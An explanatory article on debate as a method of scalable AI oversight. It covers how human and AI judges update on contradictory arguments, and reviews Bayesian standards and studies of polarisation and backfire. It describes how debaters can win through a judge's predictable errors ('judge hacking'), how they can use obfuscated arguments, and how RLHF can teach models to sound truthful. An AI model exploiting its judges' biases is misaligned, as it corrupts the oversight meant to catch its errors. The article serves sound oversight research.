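# How human and AI judges weigh contradictory arguments in debate-based AI oversight

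## What a debate asks of its judge

Debate is one of several proposed methods for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor lacks the skill or time to check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method.

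The need for debate comes from how developers train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. This works as long as people can tell good output from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people cannot, the training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run.

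Irving and colleagues describe tasks that are progressively harder for people to supervise. People can perform some tasks themselves, such as labelling a photograph, and a system can learn by copying them. Other tasks are too hard for any person to perform but easy to judge, such as a robot's backflip. Harder still to judge are answers with flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but the person then has to decide whether it is real, and a reply to the criticism may have flaws of its own. If the exchange continues until the person has enough information to decide, it becomes a debate.

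### One debate from question to reward

Suppose a road official has to decide whether a 30-tonne crane may cross an old bridge. The answer is in 400 pages of inspection records, which she has neither the time nor the training to read. Two AI systems have read them. One must argue that the crane may cross, and the other that it may not.

The first debater argues that the records give the bridge a limit of 40 tonnes. The second replies that a later survey found rust and cut the limit to 25. The official had been leaning towards yes and now leans towards no. In the next round the first debater answers that the survey covered the footbridge alongside, and quotes its title page as evidence. The official knows nothing about rust, but she can tell from the title page which bridge was surveyed. The second debater has no sound reply, and the official's verdict is yes.

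Training then rewards the first debater and penalises the second by the same amount, which makes the game zero-sum. It also adjusts both systems towards whatever would have won, so after thousands of debates they have learned what wins verdicts.

The official saw almost none of the records, by design. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible points and counterpoints on a question as a branching tree, far too large to show anyone. A debate follows one path through the tree. If both debaters are strong and each makes its best arguments, the outcome is evidence about the paths they didn't take. They compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play a single game of Go. The amateur can infer that the winner is probably the better player, even without being able to evaluate any of the moves.

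In the original design, unlike in this example, Irving and colleagues let the agents choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either to lie. Experimenters usually assign the sides because they want to know whether an honest debater beats a dishonest one. If it beats any liar, a system trained to win should become honest. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) highlights a problem with assigning sides, which is that a debater defending the wrong answer is lying only if it believes the answer is wrong. If it believes the answer is right, it may argue as well as its opponent, and the experiment no longer measures how hard it is to lie.

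The debate is also mainly a training exercise. Once training is over, the system can state its answer with no opponent and no judge. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most of the debates. A judge's habits therefore affect more than the debate at hand. If a certain kind of argument reliably misleads judges, the model can learn to make the same mistake, and the debaters learn to use that argument. Debate training has already been tried. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that it makes models less prone to reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) than a standard method in which an AI model supplies the feedback.

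### Where the method relies on the judge

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hope that if this is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

The intuition is that a liar must support each false claim with another, until one of them contradicts a fact that the judge can check. The paper illustrates this with a photograph that only the debaters can see. The honest debater says that it shows a cat and points to the cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed that it shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. But grass would continue above and below that spot, and the green doesn't.

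The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie can only mean that lying wins fewer verdicts, so it depends on the judge accepting the refutation. She must recognise the checkable fact as decisive when the debaters reach it. She must also count one exposed falsehood against a debater even if that debater's other points still appeal to her, which Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find unnatural. Finally, her opinion must settle. If each new statement still changes her mind at the end of the debate, they write, the method is not working, and experimenters can detect this by asking for her opinion along the way.

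Above all, a judge must be willing to give up something she already believes. Irving and colleagues ask what happens if a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, and they cite belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is instead of by its logic. If the road official had been certain that old bridges are unsafe, the title page might not have changed her mind, and the training process would have rewarded the wrong debater. Irving and colleagues suggest possible remedies, such as majority votes and training for judges, but offer no assurance that people judge well enough without them.

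The paper's formal result is an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. A judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. The same judge, hearing two perfect debaters, can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. The proof assumes a judge who is limited but never makes a mistake, so it does not settle what a debate asks of a fallible judge.

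The paper's one experiment is an early example of debate before a judge that makes mistakes. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, two AI players, one honest and one dishonest, saw the whole image, committed to a digit in advance, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Accuracy rose to 88.9%. The classifier's mistakes with random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have a stroke. Whatever the cause, the liar's wins were concentrated where this judge was weakest. Researchers now use the term judge hacking for winning through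 a judge's predictable errors.

Debate can fail even with a faultless judge, because a debater may offer an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats this problem separately from the quality of human judgment. The paper sketches an argument that a debate-trained system is safe, and lists "good human input" among the key assumptions, meaning that human verdicts, or a model's imitation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that come up in practice.

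### Consultancy and hidden texts

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a condition without a second debater, to find out what the second debater contributes. The judge sees the same two answers but talks to a single expert, the consultant, whom the experimenters assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The judge can ask questions but has to raise any objections herself. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person also deals with one expert who may be unreliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that everyday use of AI is similar, because a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

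With human experts arguing in both conditions, Michael and colleagues' judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. It is less clear how much this gap means, because Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, consider consultancy a weak baseline. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, and a real AI system may be right much more often. They therefore added a comparison in which the judge answers without help and another, called open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. In open consultancy, the AI judges found the consultant just as convincing when it chose wrongly as when it chose rightly, which is a bad sign for any training that relies on a single adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also avoids forcing a model to argue for a wrong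 answer. Its judge sees a stronger model's proposed answer and, in the debate condition, a critic's view of that answer.

A second difficulty is that experimenters must know the right answer in order to score the judge, but the judge must be unable to work it out. In 2018 few AI systems outperformed people at anything worth debating, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters a source that the judge cannot see. This information asymmetry substitutes for an advantage in reasoning. In Michael and colleagues' version, the debaters read science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters, and the judge read only their arguments and short quotations verified by the software. Each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story.

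Their judges also stated a credence, the probability they gave to each answer, after every round, and then chose whether to stop. A judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final credence in the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops after two extra rounds with 90% on the right answer scores about −0.25. With 90% on the wrong answer the score is about −3.4, far worse than the −1 for declaring an even split at the outset. Each debater's score was log₂ of the credence that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, so the debaters were competing directly for the judge's belief.

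Debates about a short story the judge can't read allow clean measurement, because nobody arrives with a view about an obscure story. In 91% of the debates, the judge's starting confidence was between 45% and 55%. This is also a serious limitation for studying contradictory arguments, since such judges have almost no prior belief to defend. Kenton and colleagues add that an advanced AI would differ from its judge in many kinds of reasoning and knowledge, and that hiding an article from the judge reproduces only a small part of that difference.

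Carro and colleagues drop the hidden text. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, argues both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments. The judges are weaker models or people without expertise in those developments. About half of the judges start with a false general belief about the topic, so the experiment can measure whether a judge can be talked out of a mistake or into one.

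### Why the judge became a subject for experiment

Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that nobody could settle how good judges are through theory or better machine learning. They describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who drops her biases once someone points them out could produce debates less biased than she is. A judge with too much confirmation bias, who welcomes misleading evidence for her view and resists correction, could produce debates more biased than she is, because the best strategy is to exploit her bias. This suggested to them a threshold of judge ability above which debate works and below which it fails. They called this an intuition and cautioned that the region in between might be very wide, or that the threshold might vary so much by question that even strong judges often fall short. They did not know which side of the threshold people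 are on.

AI systems of the time could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters and the judge. The experiment would test whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. Unpractised debaters may lose because they lie badly, but that is little evidence that a system trained at length to win would also lose by lying.

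Their own informal trials show that a judge can fail simply by misunderstanding the question. This happened to a layperson judging a debate about theoretical computer science, who then picked the dishonest debater. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. Two anecdotes prove little, but they suggest that the rules of a debate can affect how well a judge appears to perform.

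Irving and Askell put seven questions to social scientists:

1. How good are people at judging debates without selection or training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones, preferably without already knowing the right answers?
3. Does skill at judging in one field carry over to others?
4. Can practice or teaching make people better judges?
5. Which kinds of question do people judge well, and which badly?
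6. Would limits on the debaters' style, such as a rule of calm factual statements, make judging easier?
7. Do several judges together do better than one, and how should they combine their views?

UK AISI still draws on this list for its own open problems about human judges. Most of the answers depend on what a judge does when two arguments cannot both be correct. Three responses matter most. A judge may update on the strength of the arguments, moving towards the better-supported answer as far as the evidence warrants, and probability theory provides a standard for how far that is. Judges may polarise, each moving further towards a prior belief, so that two people who started on opposite sides end further apart after the same debate. Or a judge may compromise, moving further towards the middle than the strength of the arguments justifies because there are two sides.

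## How a judge should weigh two contradictory arguments

Bayes' rule sets how far a judge should move, given where she started and how strong the arguments are. It is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1, because 80 is four times 20. The rule is

odds after the debate = likelihood ratio × odds before the debate

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. In a debate the evidence is the whole exchange, so the judge has to estimate how many times more likely the debate was to go this way if the answer is yes than if it is no.

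Suppose two judges read the same debate, which has a likelihood ratio of 3:1 in favour of the true answer. The first judge starts with a credence of 80% in that answer, so her odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92%. The second starts at 20%, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%.

Both judges moved towards the truth, the first by 12 points and the second by 23, which narrowed the gap between them from 60 points to about 49. Neither made a mistake, but they still give opposite verdicts because the second judge is below 50%. Someone who saw only the verdicts might wrongly think that the debate had driven them apart, or that the second judge had ignored it. Another independent debate of the same strength would take her to 69% and change her verdict.

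The ratio has to cover both sides' arguments. If two arguments bear on the question independently, their ratios multiply, so a ratio of 6 to 1 for yes and another of 2 to 1 for no combine to 3 to 1 for yes. But debaters' arguments are rarely independent, because debaters spend much of their time attacking each other's arguments. In the bridge debate, the survey reporting rust was strong evidence against crossing, but it no longer counted as evidence once the title page showed that it covered the footbridge.

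### Polarisation, compromise and under-reaction

This table uses the same two judges to show the other responses. The first row follows from Bayes' rule, and the rest are illustrations.

| Response to a 3-to-1 debate | Judge who starts at 80% | Judge who starts at 20% | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 92% | 43% | 49 points |
| Under-reaction | 85% | 30% | 55 points |
| Compromise | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
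| Polarisation | 88% | 12% | 76 points |

Two judges polarise when they start on opposite sides of 50% and the higher credence rises while the lower one falls. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, contrast this with parallel updating, in which both people move in the same direction. A wider gap is not enough to show polarisation. If judges at 55% and 10% both correctly apply a ratio of 3 to 1, they end at 79% and 25%, so the gap grows from 45 points to 54 even though both credences rose. Detecting polarisation also requires looking at both judges, because the one who went from 80% to 88% is close to where she should be and her credences alone don't show the problem.

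Under-reaction means moving in the direction the arguments support but stopping short. At the extreme, the judge doesn't move at all.

A judge compromises when she moves further towards 50% than the likelihood ratio warrants. For the judge at 80%, any move downwards counts, because the debate should have raised her estimate. The judge at 20% should rise to 43%, so she compromises only if she goes beyond that. We can't tell from one debate why she went too far, since she may simply have overrated the winning argument. Over many debates we should be able to tell, because a judge who overrates arguments will sometimes go well past 50%, while a judge who compromises will tend to stop near it.

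These measures fail at one starting point, 50%, because they can't distinguish under-reacting from compromising there. A judge who starts at 50% and is still there after a 3-to-1 debate may be doing either. Michael and colleagues' judges nearly always started close to 50%, so we can learn little from their changes in credence about which of the two they were prone to.

### When the middle is the right place to end

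Evenly matched arguments have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they should not change a judge's credence. A judge who was at 80% before the debate should stay at 80%, and only a judge who started at 50% should end there. A credence of 50% is also correct when the arguments exactly offset the judge's prior belief, as when a judge at 80% hears arguments that favor the other side 4 to 1. When one side's arguments are clearly stronger, 50% is usually an error. A judge who starts at 50% and hears arguments that favor one side 3 to 1 should move to 75% for that side, and she would be ignoring the debate if she stayed at 50%.

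When experimenters assign the sides in a debate, both answers will have an advocate whichever is true, so the disagreement itself has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the judge no reason to credit both sides. Disagreement means more when two competent people have studied the same evidence and reached their own conclusions. Even then, Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, rejects the view that they must split the difference whatever the evidence supports. One of them may have weighed the evidence correctly and the other not, and a rule based only on the spread of opinion ignores this.

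### A test that needs no answer key

Suppose the judge who is 80% confident in her answer knows that the debate will favour one answer or the other by 3 to 1. By her own estimate, there is a 65% chance that it will favour her answer and raise her confidence to 92%, and a 35% chance that it will go against her and lower it to 57%. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is still 80%, because the smaller rise is more likely than the larger fall.

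If a judge follows Bayes' rule, her credence before reading a debate must equal the credence she expects to have afterwards. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If she expected the debate to leave her more convinced, she would already have a reason to be more convinced now.

Researchers can use this property to look for bias without knowing the right answers. They can check whether, across many debates in which judges started at 80%, the final credences average 80%. They can also check whether credence tends to shift towards the debater who speaks last or the answer listed first, since a judge knows both orders before reading the debate.

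*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) adds a test of how much a person's beliefs move over time. It shows that a Bayesian's beliefs must, on average, move as much as her uncertainty falls, where movement is the squared change in her credence *p* and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). In the example above, the expected movement and the expected reduction in uncertainty are both 0.028. A judge who often swings between 20% and 80% and finishes near 50% has moved much more than her uncertainty has fallen, which should be rare if she is Bayesian. The test makes precise the demand by Irving and colleagues that a judge's opinion settle before the debate ends.

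A failed test doesn't show what went wrong. Carro and colleagues gave about half of their judges an initial false belief, and a sound judge should on average move away from a false belief. Likewise, judges who drift to the middle from both ends may be compromising, or they may have started out overconfident and been corrected. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by presenting the same arguments in a different order. Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, relies on the principle that the order in which someone acquires evidence makes no difference to what she should believe based on it. If swapping two opening statements changes a judge's final credence, the judge's prior belief can't explain the change.

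### When polarisation can be rational

Two judges who agree on the likelihood ratio cannot polarise, because they both multiply their odds by the same number. Many psychologists therefore took polarisation as proof of irrationality. Jern and colleagues object that reasonable people may disagree about the ratio.

A model of a well-known experiment on the death penalty illustrates this. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. Bob believes the reverse on both counts. They agree that nine studies in ten reach the correct result when the experts are right, and that researcher bias makes a study equally likely to go either way when the experts are wrong. Alice and Bob then read two studies with opposite results. Because this is more likely if the experts are wrong, both become more confident that the experts are wrong, and each takes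 this as support for their own view. With the model's numbers, Alice's confidence that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to 88%, while Bob's falls from 20% to 12%. The same two studies multiply Alice's odds of deterrence by about 1.8 and divide Bob's by the same factor.

This kind of rational polarisation requires two people to disagree about some factor, other than the answer, that affects what evidence turns up. When Jern and colleagues generated such situations at random, 20,000 at a time, between 5% and 12% of them produced polarisation. In an AI debate, the factor might be how reliable the debaters' source is, or whether one of the systems tends to mislead. Jern and colleagues don't claim that people in the earlier experiments reasoned like Alice and Bob, only that those experiments can't rule it out. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* reports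 that ideally rational agents can polarise even with unlimited shared evidence.

To see whether people behave this way, Jern and colleagues gave 417 online participants a medical puzzle. A patient had one of four invented diseases, which fell into two classes. Participants saw a chart of how common each disease was, said which class they thought more likely and how sure they were, and then saw two contradictory test results. For one group, one result pointed to a common disease in the favoured class and the other to a rare disease in the other class. The result pointing to the rare disease was probably a false alarm, so these participants should have become more certain. A second group saw results that should have made them less certain, and a control group saw results that cancelled out and should have left their certainty unchanged.

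Some participants also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, after a reminder that both could not be. Among these, 43% of the first group became more certain, against 22% of the controls, and 63% of the second group became less certain, against 39% of the controls. So people responded to the structure of the evidence, but many still got it wrong, and without the reminder the most common response in the first group was to become less certain. The control results may be the most relevant to debate. The controls should not have changed their estimates, but with invented diseases and nothing at stake, 38% or 39% moved towards the middle, nearly twice as many as the 20% to 22% who moved away from it.

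In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that models like this one miss an important feature of real people, who can often predict how their opinions will change. Alice passes the martingale test because she didn't know that the studies would conflict, and so couldn't have predicted that she would become more confident. Dorst, however, had books by Steven Pinker and Thomas Piketty on his shelf, and could tell beforehand that reading Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and reading Piketty would make him less so.

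One explanation is that people look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike. Kelly points out that the flaws they find are often real, and a real flaw is a good reason to reject an argument, whatever prompted the search. He concludes that a person who doesn't know her search was lopsided can reasonably hold the resulting belief. Once she knows, she should be less confident in the belief it favoured.

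Dorst goes further and argues that polarisation can be rational even when a person sees it coming. In his example, someone has a few seconds to decide whether a string of letters and gaps can be completed to make a word. Half the strings can be, and she finds the word in half of those. She is certain there is a word when she finds one. When she doesn't, a standard Bayesian would put the probability that there is one at one in three, which makes the average over all the strings 50%, as the martingale property requires. But Dorst thinks that a string may contain faint hints of a word, and that she should respond to them even though she can't be sure she is reading them correctly. It would then be rational for her to put the probability at two in three when she has missed a word and at one in three when there is none, which raises her average to 58%. She can foresee this rise, yet she is never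 further from the truth than the standard Bayesian. Searching an argument for flaws has the same structure, because a judge who finds a flaw knows the argument has one, while a judge who finds none may have missed one.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects this. It argues that a person who has a credence for every combination of what is true and what she might notice can update on whatever she notices, including hints, and her credence will then not rise predictably. If her beliefs still drift, she has made an error or taken a shortcut. A comment on the essay illustrates the objection with a bet. Suppose she now values a bet that pays a dollar on heads at 50 cents and expects to value it at 52 cents after the search. A trader could buy heads now for 50 cents, arrange to buy tails afterwards for 48, and so pay 98 cents for a certain dollar.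 Dorst maintains that the updates he describes do not expose her to a guaranteed loss. A second commenter replies to the first that Dorst might refuse to fix the later price in advance, but asks what reason he could have for refusing.

For debate, it matters less who is right, because a debater can learn to exploit a predictable shift in the judge's opinion whether or not the judge is to blame for it. Dorst shows that a long series of such shifts can take someone from 50% to near certainty. His model also suggests why debate might help. The shift disappears if the reader is sure to discover any flaw that exists, and in a debate each side has an opponent who is rewarded for exposing its flaws. The judge no longer has to be equally suspicious of both arguments, because the debaters search for the flaws. This fails for obfuscated arguments, which have flaws that neither debater can find.

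### When each side has picked its best case

So far the examples have treated evidence as something a judge comes across. In a debate, someone has chosen it to persuade her.

Suppose six in ten inspection reports on a safe bridge are favourable, and four in ten on an unsafe one. A favourable report picked at random has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise a judge's confidence that the bridge is safe from 50% to 60%. Now suppose a debater reads five reports and shows her the best. At least one of the five will be favourable 99% of the time if the bridge is safe, and 92% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.07, so her confidence should rise only to 52%. A debater with hundreds of reports to choose from can almost always find a favourable one, so showing it to her provides almost no evidence that the bridge is safe.

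In Kelly's example, your only source of news about Leopold passes on whatever makes him look bad and holds back the rest. You may reasonably think badly of him until you learn that the news is filtered, and then you have to adjust your opinion. A judge in a debate knows from the start that the arguments are filtered.

Knowing about it may not fully protect her. Dorst suggests that people recognise good arguments more easily than bad ones, because the bad arguments that survive tend to sound good. If so, a reader who takes in an argument without examining it will, on average, move towards its conclusion. In his numerical example, the average credence rises from 50% to 53%.

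The judge should therefore ask how likely a skilled debater would be to make a case this good if the debater's answer were false. If that is just as likely as when the answer is true, the case has a likelihood ratio of 1, however well it reads. A weak case can be informative, because it was the best the debater could find. A point that the other side had good reason to answer but could not can also be informative. The title page in the bridge debate is strong evidence because the first debater would have had no such page to quote if the survey had covered the road bridge.

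### Calibration and the Brier score

When researchers do know the right answers, they can score a judge's credences directly. A judge is calibrated if her credence matches how often she is right, so that 70% of the answers she holds at 70% are correct. The Brier score is the average squared gap between credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Dorst uses a version that adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, which doubles the figures when there are two.)

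A judge who always says 50% is off by 0.5 every time, so her average squared error is 0.25 on any set of questions. If the first and second answers on the list are correct equally often, she is also perfectly calibrated. Calibration alone therefore can't show that a judge has learned anything from a debate.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty about uncertainty. A judge who is right 70% of the time and says 70% scores 0.21 on average. If she says 90% instead, she scores 0.25, the same as a judge who always says 50%. The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used also rewards honest credences, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

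The two judges who began at 80% and 20% had an average Brier score of 0.34 before the debate. Following Bayes' rule lowers it to 0.17, even though one of them still gives the wrong verdict. The polarised pair in the table scores 0.39, which is worse than before the debate. The compromising pair scores about 0.21, but only the judge who started out wrong improves. The score of the judge who started out right worsens from 0.04 to 0.16. An average score can therefore make compromise look like good judgment when many judges begin with false beliefs, so researchers need to score judges separately by their initial beliefs.

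## Polarisation: when the same arguments drive judges apart

The polarised judges in the previous section were hypothetical. Much of the case that real people behave like them rests on one experiment with 48 students. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence on whether it deters crime, and both groups reported that their views had hardened. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) repeated the experiment with online participants and got similar answers, but concluded that these don't show that mixed evidence polarises people.

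### The death penalty experiment

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, all with strong and consistent views. Each student then read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared the same states before and after they adopted it. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method can't explain why students preferred one result.

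For each study, a student read a card that gave only the result and rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how far it had changed her views. She then read about the study's method, criticisms of it and the replies to them. She rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, explained her ratings in writing, and rated again how far her views had changed.

Guess and Coppock reprint the results in the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* When rating how convincing the studies were, supporters of the death penalty gave an average of 1.4 to the study that found deterrence and −1.8 to the other. Opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. Opponents therefore showed their bias mostly by rating the study they disliked harshly, since they found even the study they liked barely convincing. After reading both, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points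 further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

When students had read only the results, both groups reported moving towards each study's conclusion. The finding of deterrence moved supporters 1.3 points towards the death penalty and opponents 0.4 points. Their reports diverged only after they had read the details, criticisms and replies, when each group said that both studies had strengthened its view. Opponents now said that the study finding deterrence had moved them 0.9 points against the death penalty. If these reports were accurate, they would be worrying for debate, because criticisms and replies are most of what a judge reads.

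### Biased assimilation, polarisation and backfire

People cite this experiment as evidence for polarisation, biased assimilation and backfire. Biased assimilation means rating an argument as stronger because its conclusion agrees with one's prior belief. Backfire, which Guess and Coppock call backlash, means that evidence moves someone away from the conclusion it supports.

Two people who show biased assimilation can polarise even if neither shows backfire. Suppose one judge is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and another is 20% sure. They read two equally good studies with opposite results. Each judge treats the study that supports her view as 3-to-1 evidence and the other study as only 1.5-to-1 evidence, which is biased assimilation. Neither study backfires, because each moves both judges towards its result. For example, reading only the opposing study would lower the first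 judge's credence from 80% to 73%. But after reading both studies, the first judge is 89% sure and the second is 11% sure, so they have polarised.

An experiment that finds no backfire therefore doesn't rule out polarisation. To rule it out, researchers have to give people evidence on both sides and measure their views afterwards.

### Reported change and measured change

Lord and colleagues asked the students how much their attitudes had changed, rather than measuring those attitudes before and after the evidence. Such a question is hard to answer accurately. A student who has just written down everything wrong with a study may report a change because she now feels strongly about the subject, even if she felt just as strongly an hour earlier.

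In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies using essays on two controversial issues. They found substantial biased assimilation, which was associated with the attitude change that people reported, and they found polarisation in reported change on the death penalty. However, the online appendix cites five replications published between 1985 and 2012, including this one, and concludes that no replication has found polarisation by comparing attitudes measured before and after.

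Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, are slightly less dismissive. They conclude that genuine polarisation after mixed evidence occurs, but infrequently. They define it as a shift from a moderate view to an extreme one, and call a shift from neutral to moderate "articulating a position". The distinction matters for debate because a judge who moves from 50% to 65% has formed an opinion, which is what the debate was for. Their conclusion is also compatible with the failed replications, since a few people can become more extreme without much effect on a group's average.

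Guess and Coppock's replication shows how convincing the self-reports can look. In 2014, they gave 118 online participants the same kind of mixed evidence, in the same format and with the same questions.

| Average answer, on a scale from −8 to 8 | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
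| How convincing: study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

The reported polarisation was even larger than in 1979, perhaps because participants answered with on-screen sliders. But Guess and Coppock also measured these participants' attitudes before and after, and the two measures of change gave different results.

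### What happens with a comparison group

Guess and Coppock think the original design had a more basic flaw than self-reporting. Every student saw the same mixed evidence, so nobody could know how their views would have changed with different evidence. In their own experiment, they randomly assigned participants to read two studies finding deterrence, two finding the opposite, two with inconclusive results, or one of the mixed pairs. According to the paper's *Errata*, the corrected sample was 686 participants, of whom 287 supported the death penalty, 395 opposed it and four had no recorded starting view.

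Participants rated their belief in deterrence from 1 to 7. Among both supporters and opponents, this belief was about one point higher after reading two studies in favour of deterrence than after reading two against it. For the supporters, most of the difference came from the unwelcome studies against deterrence, each of which lowered their belief by about a third of a point. This pattern is called parallel persuasion: both groups move in the same direction by similar amounts, so they still disagree.

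The same experiment allows a direct test of polarisation, by comparing people who read one study on each side with people who read two inconclusive studies. Polarisation would mean that the conflicting studies raised supporters' belief in deterrence and lowered opponents'. Among both supporters and opponents, belief was about 0.3 points higher in those who read the conflicting studies. The estimates are too rough to rule out some polarisation, since the gap between supporters and opponents could have grown by nearly half a point without being detectable. They do rule out a divergence nearly as large as the one participants reported, if the two scales are at all comparable.

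The participants' support for the death penalty moved less than their belief in deterrence. Going from two unfavourable studies to two favourable ones shifted support by about 0.7 points among supporters and only 0.2 among opponents. That makes sense if many opponents object to the death penalty for reasons unrelated to crime rates. A judge can learn a fact from a debate and keep her view of the policy, so researchers who ask only about the policy may wrongly conclude that she learned nothing.

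Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments, on gun laws and the minimum wage. About ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando in 2016, they showed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans graphs from an invented study of gun laws. Opinions on specific policies barely moved. But when the graphs showed more gun deaths and injuries in states with strict laws, support for stricter laws fell by about seven percentage points among people who had favoured them. In the other experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Compared with seeing one video on each side, seeing two in favour of a rise increased the minimum wage people wanted by $0.60 among opponents of a rise and $1.40 among supporters. Seeing two against a rise lowered it by $0.70 among opponents and $1.70 among supporters.

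Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, although only 11 were statistically significant. These estimates are averages, so some people may still have moved the other way. In the minimum-wage experiment, preferred wages were also more spread out after one of the four pairings of opposing videos (a standard deviation of $4.28) than after videos about routine details of wage law ($2.77). Guess and Coppock point out that opinions can also spread out when everyone moves in the direction of the evidence but some people move further than others.

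### The backfire dispute

The best-known claim of backfire comes from an experiment by Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in which conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that such weapons had been found. In five experiments with more than 10,100 participants, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) found that no correction backfired on any of 52 issues, many of them chosen because they were politically divisive.

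The pair told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that people across the political spectrum generally moved at least part of the way towards the facts, but were especially happy to accept a correction when it contradicted the other side. In the terms used earlier, they seem to have under-reacted to unwelcome evidence. This is also an easier test than a debate, because people given a correction are told which claim is wrong, while a judge hears two sides each claiming to correct the other.

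*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) provides the main evidence that balanced arguments can polarise people. Taber and Lodge agreed that the self-reports in the death penalty experiment were unconvincing, but thought that later researchers had missed polarisation for two reasons. Many had used dry arguments that gave people no reason to defend their side. Many had also measured attitudes with a single question, and someone who has already chosen the most extreme answer can't choose a more extreme one.

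Their two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, therefore used arguments about gun control and affirmative action from real interest groups and political parties. Students rated the strength of four arguments on each side from 0 to 100, and answered six questions about their attitudes before and after. The experimenters told them to put their feelings aside and said they would have to explain the controversy to other students. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger, and spent their effort arguing against the others. Attitudes became more extreme, especially among students with strong views and a good knowledge of politics.

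In a separate task, students could choose which arguments to read from a board that showed only who had made them, and they favoured sources on their own side. Taber and Lodge found that this also led to polarisation. Debate prevents this kind of selection because the judge has to hear both sides, but she can still read one side more critically than the other.

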